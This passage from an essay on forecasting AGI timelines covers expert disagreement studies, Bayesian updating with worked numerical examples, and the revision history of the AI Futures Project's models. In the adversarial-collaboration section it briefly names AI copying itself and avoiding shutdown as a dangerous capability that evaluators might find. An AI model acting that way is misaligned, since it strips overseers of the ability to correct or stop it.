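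The same article tests the idea. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's results for the end of that year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on SWE-bench Verified.

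People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. Over that year, at least, forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks was not evidence of whose AGI date was more likely to be right.

However, one-year forecasts for 2025 were an easier test than what came next, and most of these people had short timelines by ordinary standards. The LEAP experts made a larger mistake over a longer period. At least some of their AGI dates probably depended on the rate of progress they got wrong, so I would not treat 2050 as unaffected. But we can't tell from the error alone whether the better date is 2045 or 2030.

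### An attempt to reach agreement

If experts disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments, bringing them together should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. It was about the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), not the date of AGI.

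The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

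At the start, the median skeptic gave catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

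Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best crux they shared was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, averaged over the possible answers.

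Some of this is built into the exercise, since two well-informed people would probably not be so far apart if the answer to a single question could be expected to bring them together. The groups also cared about different questions. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI safe, and skeptics from seeing AI seek power or help to create lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups.

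Most of the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group was older than the debate about AI. The skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

The two groups hardly disagreed about something close to AGI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

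The finding most relevant to AGI timelines is that careful people can understand each other, argue for eight weeks and barely change their minds. The belief that the world changes slowly persisted through the argument, and it leads to longer timelines as well as lower estimates of risk. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, though, so two forecasters chosen at random might come closer to agreement.

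The 5% figure probably doesn't apply to AGI timelines. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on its goals and on how governments respond, and tests of its abilities provide little evidence about either. Those tests provide more evidence about when AGI will arrive. By the end of 2030, the shortest timelines will have come true or failed, which will settle part of the dispute over dates.

Events have changed people's views more than argument has. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the same experts and superforecasters twice how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving a gap that was already small. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

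## How a forecaster should update

Events change forecasters' minds more than arguments do, so it helps to decide what an event would mean before it happens. Bayes' rule can be turned into a procedure with five steps:

1. Fix the milestone, and say whether the forecast is a median, a most likely year or a full distribution.
2. Before a result comes in, write down how probable it is if the milestone comes early and if it comes late, under each background assumption that could change its meaning.
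3. When the result arrives, update the assumption and the date together.
4. Count evidence with a common cause only once.
5. Vary the inputs to find out which of them drives the answer.

A forecaster should first check that the old and new forecasts use the same statistic and the same milestone. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast by comparing his old most likely year with a new median. Some also took the new date from a web page that showed his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The choice of milestone matters as much as the statistic. In January 2026, Lifland expected the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than his model did, but he expected AI that matches top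 experts about 1.5 years earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show the value of the second step, since others could notice her errors only because she had published the numbers. In January 2026 she forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The measured horizon then jumped from about five hours to about twelve in February, and in March she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November result, about a working week, is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She may have overcorrected, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

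In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo said that his timeline would shorten if time horizons grew at a steady or faster rate, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. It would lengthen if revenue only doubled. He gave the direction of each update but not its size, since he attached no likelihoods.

A forecaster can also write conditional forecasts, such as "67% if this benchmark measures general ability, 40% if it doesn't". *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends them for making fuzzy models easier for others to read.

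### Testing the assumption

The two forecasters in the benchmark example started with a 50% probability that AGI would arrive soon. After a benchmark saturated, the one who distrusted the benchmark lowered that probability to 46%, and the one who trusted it raised theirs to 62%. They disagreed only about whether the benchmark measures general ability.

Now suppose researchers find that models' benchmark scores predict how well the models do paid work. Call this finding F. Both forecasters give F a probability of 0.9 if K is true and 0.3 if K is false. If they already knew whether K was true, learning F would not change their probabilities for the date of AGI or for why the benchmark saturated.

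The distrustful forecaster gave K a 20% chance at first, and saturation raised that to 23%. She now divides her belief among four possibilities: 15.4% for S with K, 7.7% for late AGI with K, 30.8% for S without K, and 46.2% for late AGI without K. To update on F, she multiplies the two possibilities that include K by 0.9 and the others by 0.3, then rescales:

P(S given E and F) = (0.9 × 0.154 + 0.3 × 0.308) ÷ (0.9 × 0.231 + 0.3 × 0.769) ≈ 53%

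The same calculation moves the trusting forecaster from 62% to 65%.

F changes what the forecasters should infer from evidence they already have. It contains no direct information about when AGI will arrive, so it would have left both forecasts at 50% if the benchmark had not yet been tried on any model. If the distrustful forecaster had learned F before the benchmark saturated, her trust in the benchmark would have risen from 20% to 43%. Saturation favours AGI soon when trust is above one-third, so she would have reached the same 53% once the benchmark saturated.

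The table compares F with the opposite finding and with the saturation of a second benchmark of the same kind. It assumes that K covers both benchmarks and that, given K and the date of AGI, they saturate independently.

| Evidence | Distrusts the benchmark | Trusts the benchmark | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark saturates | 46% | 62% | 16 |
| Scores also predict paid work (F) | 53% | 65% | 12 |
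| Scores turn out not to predict it | 41% | 51% | 10 |
| Instead, a second benchmark saturates | 44% | 73% | 29 |

When two forecasters disagree about what high benchmark scores predict, another high score drives them further apart, because each interprets it as she did the first. Testing what high scores predict brings them closer, whatever the result. People who want to settle a dispute about timelines should therefore shift effort from collecting high scores to running such tests.

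This works only if both sides agree on how to interpret the test. A sceptic might say that the researchers chose paid jobs that resemble benchmark problems, in which case F would be nearly as likely without K as with it. The two sides would then disagree about the choice of jobs. That is some progress, because it is easier to check how researchers chose the jobs than whether a test measures general ability.

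### Conservation of expected evidence

The gambler at the roulette wheel broke a rule called conservation of expected evidence. The probabilities a forecaster expects to hold after a result must average out to the probability she holds now:

P(S) = P(E) × P(S given E) + P(not-E) × P(S given not-E)

The trusting forecaster thought the benchmark had a 58% chance of saturating. She would move to 62% if it did and 33% if it didn't:

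0.58 × 62% + 0.42 × 33% ≈ 50%

If a saturated benchmark favours an early date, an unsaturated one must favour a late date.

The rule explains why a forecaster might lengthen a timeline even when progress is fast. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were reasonable arguments for a jump in AI's programming ability that year, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the jump had not come. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, against about 210 historically, so progress was roughly 50% faster than the long-run trend. Someone who had expected the old trend could take that as evidence for short timelines. But suppose a forecaster had given early AGI a 40% chance and the jump a 25% chance (both figures are invented), and would have raised the chance of early AGI to 55%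 if the jump came. Without the jump, she must lower it to 35%.

Kokotajlo came close to breaking the rule in December 2025. He said he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and expected to revise his forecast in that direction within a few months, but he left his median where it was. If he expected to shorten his forecast, he should have done so already. His position is partly defensible because the rule concerns the average of the possible updates. A forecaster can think a small move toward earlier dates is likely, as long as he also sees a smaller chance of a large move toward later ones.

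The rule applies to probabilities, not to medians. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, her median is about 6.6 years away. After a year without AGI, her median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later. She could have predicted this with 90% confidence, and she has made no mistake. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bias.

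New evidence can also make a forecaster more uncertain. In replies to readers of the December model, Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, said that a year of new data should reduce his uncertainty on average but might easily increase it. Evidence against short timelines spreads the remaining probability over more years.

A forecaster can use a consequence of the rule to check her record. If she starts at probability *p* and follows a question until it is settled, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if she starts at 50%. A 10-point change adds 0.01, so someone who moves 10 points every month will reach 0.25 in about two years, even without counting her last change, when the question is settled. If she does this on many questions, she is reacting to noise.

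A single large swing in a forecast is little evidence that the forecaster is updating badly. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how forecasts then became longer than they had been before in the second half of the year. If someone's probability of AGI by a given date went from 50% up to 70% and then down to 45%, the squared changes would add up to 0.04 + 0.0625, or about 0.10. A person with good reasons for both changes could easily move that much.

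### Which questions are worth answering

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures to compare possible cruxes. Value of information is how much one forecaster expects an answer to change her mind. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. Let *c* be the answer "yes", let *p* be her present probability, and let *a* and *b* be the present probabilities of two people who disagree. In simple versions:

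value of information = P(c) × |p after yes − p| + P(not-c) × |p after no − p|

value of discrimination = |a − b| − [P(c) × |a after yes − b after yes| + P(not-c) × |a after no − b after no|]

In the second formula, P(c) can be the average of the two people's probabilities.

One of the institute's examples is a person who gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She thinks a certain question has a 20% chance of the answer "yes", which would lower her to 6.2%, while "no" would raise her to 29.7%. The value of information is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. The two halves of the sum are equal, as conservation of expected evidence requires. (The institute also compares questions with what an oracle could tell a forecaster, and its percentages there fit a logarithmic measure that gives more weight to large revisions.)

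When the formulas are applied to whether AGI comes soon, they rank the two kinds of evidence from the benchmark example differently. The forecasters start from 46% and 62%.

| Question | Value to the distrustful forecaster | Value to the trusting forecaster | Value of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a second benchmark saturate? | 1.9 points | 14.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Do scores predict paid work? | 5.7 points | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |

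The trusting forecaster has good reason to follow the next benchmark closely, because she will learn more from it than from anything else in the table. But it will probably widen the dispute, so its value of discrimination is negative. The study of paid work should close more than a quarter of the 16-point gap, whereas the best crux in the institute's own project on AI catastrophe closed about 5% of the gap in that project.

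METR's report on Anthropic is like the second benchmark. It was very informative for people who already believed that automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, but Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines mostly dispute that link. A question about the link itself would better distinguish between the two views, such as whether AI, once it has taken over most AI research, improves quickly at jobs where data are slow to collect. Forecasters may not get that answer until it is of little use to them.

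### A record of revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts with its reasons, so outsiders can check how it handled each kind of evidence. Its model first extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish, measured against effective compute, to the length an Automated Coder would need. It then estimates when a company will have that much effective compute, allowing for AI's help with research. Finally, it projects improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, up to superintelligence. The forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges they consider plausible, which gives a distribution of dates.

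The December 2025 version of the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the old version gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they didn't. The new one gave December 2031.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it automates all coding | about 2 years later |
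| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings implied. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. For example, the old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding.

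A forecaster should leave a wide margin around a model's date when errors in the model can move it by years and new data move it by months. Lifland allowed for such errors in April 2025, when he chose a median of 2030 although the model gave late 2028. In December he again chose a later date than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes.

New measurements drove the April 2026 revision, in which Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues had added three new models to their data and adopted METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, because one model had impressed him. On a plain exponential starting from a 1.5-hour horizon, the faster doubling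 brings the date forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by about six, so most of his revision rested on a trend that other people could check.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their team's own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Scoring each prediction separately instead of by category gave a median of 84%, so the choice of average mattered a good deal. By July they had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

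The dates hardly moved in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The team added these because nobody knew which time horizon was long enough and people disagreed about the shape of the curve. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and the team became somewhat more confident.

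That agreement deserved less weight than it got. Kokotajlo had supplied the guesses for all three methods, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored its existing views. Three months later, METR's findings implied a speed-up that even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. This time the mistake was in the other direction, because Lifland had assumed that unknown errors would make AGI arrive later than the model predicted, when they could just as well have made it arrive sooner.

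A surprise of that size should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought the speed-up had a 30% chance under a rival model, compared with 4% under this one. Her odds of 9 to 1 are multiplied by 0.04 ÷ 0.30, which leaves her about 55% sure. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong, without reaching firm conclusions. They also kept the model and threw out every run that didn't match the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That date depends on a small and unusual subset of runs from a model that had just failed a test.

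They also used simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and people's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but the evidence behind them comes mostly from the same few months at the same company. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 8 and take a forecaster from 50% to 89%. If all three reflect one cause, the odds only double, which takes her to 67%. The right update here is probably nearer the lower figure.

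### Finding the input that matters

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before.

Theory provides little help in choosing the shape of the growth curve. Lifland expects faster-than-exponential growth because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. A physicist who commented on the December model objected that any finite system has a finite horizon, and that a plain exponential with a shorter required horizon would do. Kokotajlo called that reasonable. With his other settings unchanged, switching to a plain exponential delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder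 by five years, to 2034, and then using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. But he doubted that the other settings should stay unchanged, since someone who rejects the accelerating curve should probably also accept a shorter required horizon. A forecaster should change inputs that depend on the same belief together, because testing them separately exaggerates how much each one matters.

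Kwa built a model with eight inputs that doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI never automates all of AI research and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Researchers are therefore twice as fast when AI has automated 50% of the work and 100 times as fast when it has automated 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

That date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much effective compute must grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for that growth is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Both inputs would have to be near the pessimistic end to delay 99% automation beyond 2036.

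This is useful evidence that the early dates don't depend on an accelerating curve. But Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the inputs as educated guesses. Both models also assume that more effective compute will keep automating more of the work. If that assumption is wrong, changing the numbers in either model won't reveal it.

### Whether the numbers are made up

A forecaster who writes "0.6" beside a hypothesis has largely invented the figure. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In December, Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo thought three years was enough. The blogger titotal attacked the project's earlier model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

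A forecaster who calls a saturated benchmark "somewhat encouraging" instead of giving numbers has still guessed how likely that result was under each hypothesis, and nobody can check whether her guesses are consistent. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) provides some evidence that precise numbers are informative. It used data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that rounding people's probabilities into a few broad categories made them less accurate. But those questions had answers within months or a few years, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI.

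Forecasters can make it harder for themselves to choose convenient numbers by making their estimates before checking what those estimates imply. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he set his curve for time horizons by first asking himself how hard it would be for AI to progress from one task length to another. He did this without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, then fitted the curve to them. He still gave some weight to past data, though he was unsure how much they deserved.

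It also helps to try a range of estimates. The distrustful forecaster thought that, if the benchmark measured little, saturation had a 40% chance if AGI was near and a 60% chance if it was far off. If she changes both to 50%, her forecast after saturation is 54% instead of 46%, so she should conclude that the benchmark is hardly any evidence either way. The same change moves the trusting forecaster only from 62% to 64%, so the trusting forecaster's conclusion doesn't depend on those two guesses.

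### Whether it is safer not to update

Leaving a forecast unchanged because the evidence is hard to interpret amounts to claiming that the evidence was exactly as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, which is often implausible.

Doubt about the evidence is a reason for a smaller update. Take the forecaster who moved from 20% to 43% after METR's report, having judged such a finding 60% likely if a Superhuman AI Researcher was near and 20% likely if it wasn't. Suppose she now thinks there is an even chance that the report says nothing about the date, in which case she would have given it 40% either way. She averages the probabilities:

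likelihood ratio = (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.7

Her forecast rises to 29%. To justify staying at 20%, she would need to be certain that the report was uninformative.

A person can revise her forecast without adopting plans that would be disastrous if the revision were wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares its forecasts to war games, which help armies prepare even though nobody can predict a war precisely, and recommends plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty, including the possibility of very early AGI. The same reasoning applies to very late AGI, which would leave anyone who had given up a pension or a degree worse off.

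Even a forecaster who ignores all news about AI has to update as time passes. If she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and the year ends without it, she must divide that 10% among the later years and "never". Each of them then becomes about 11% more likely, so a 9% chance for 2028 becomes 10%.
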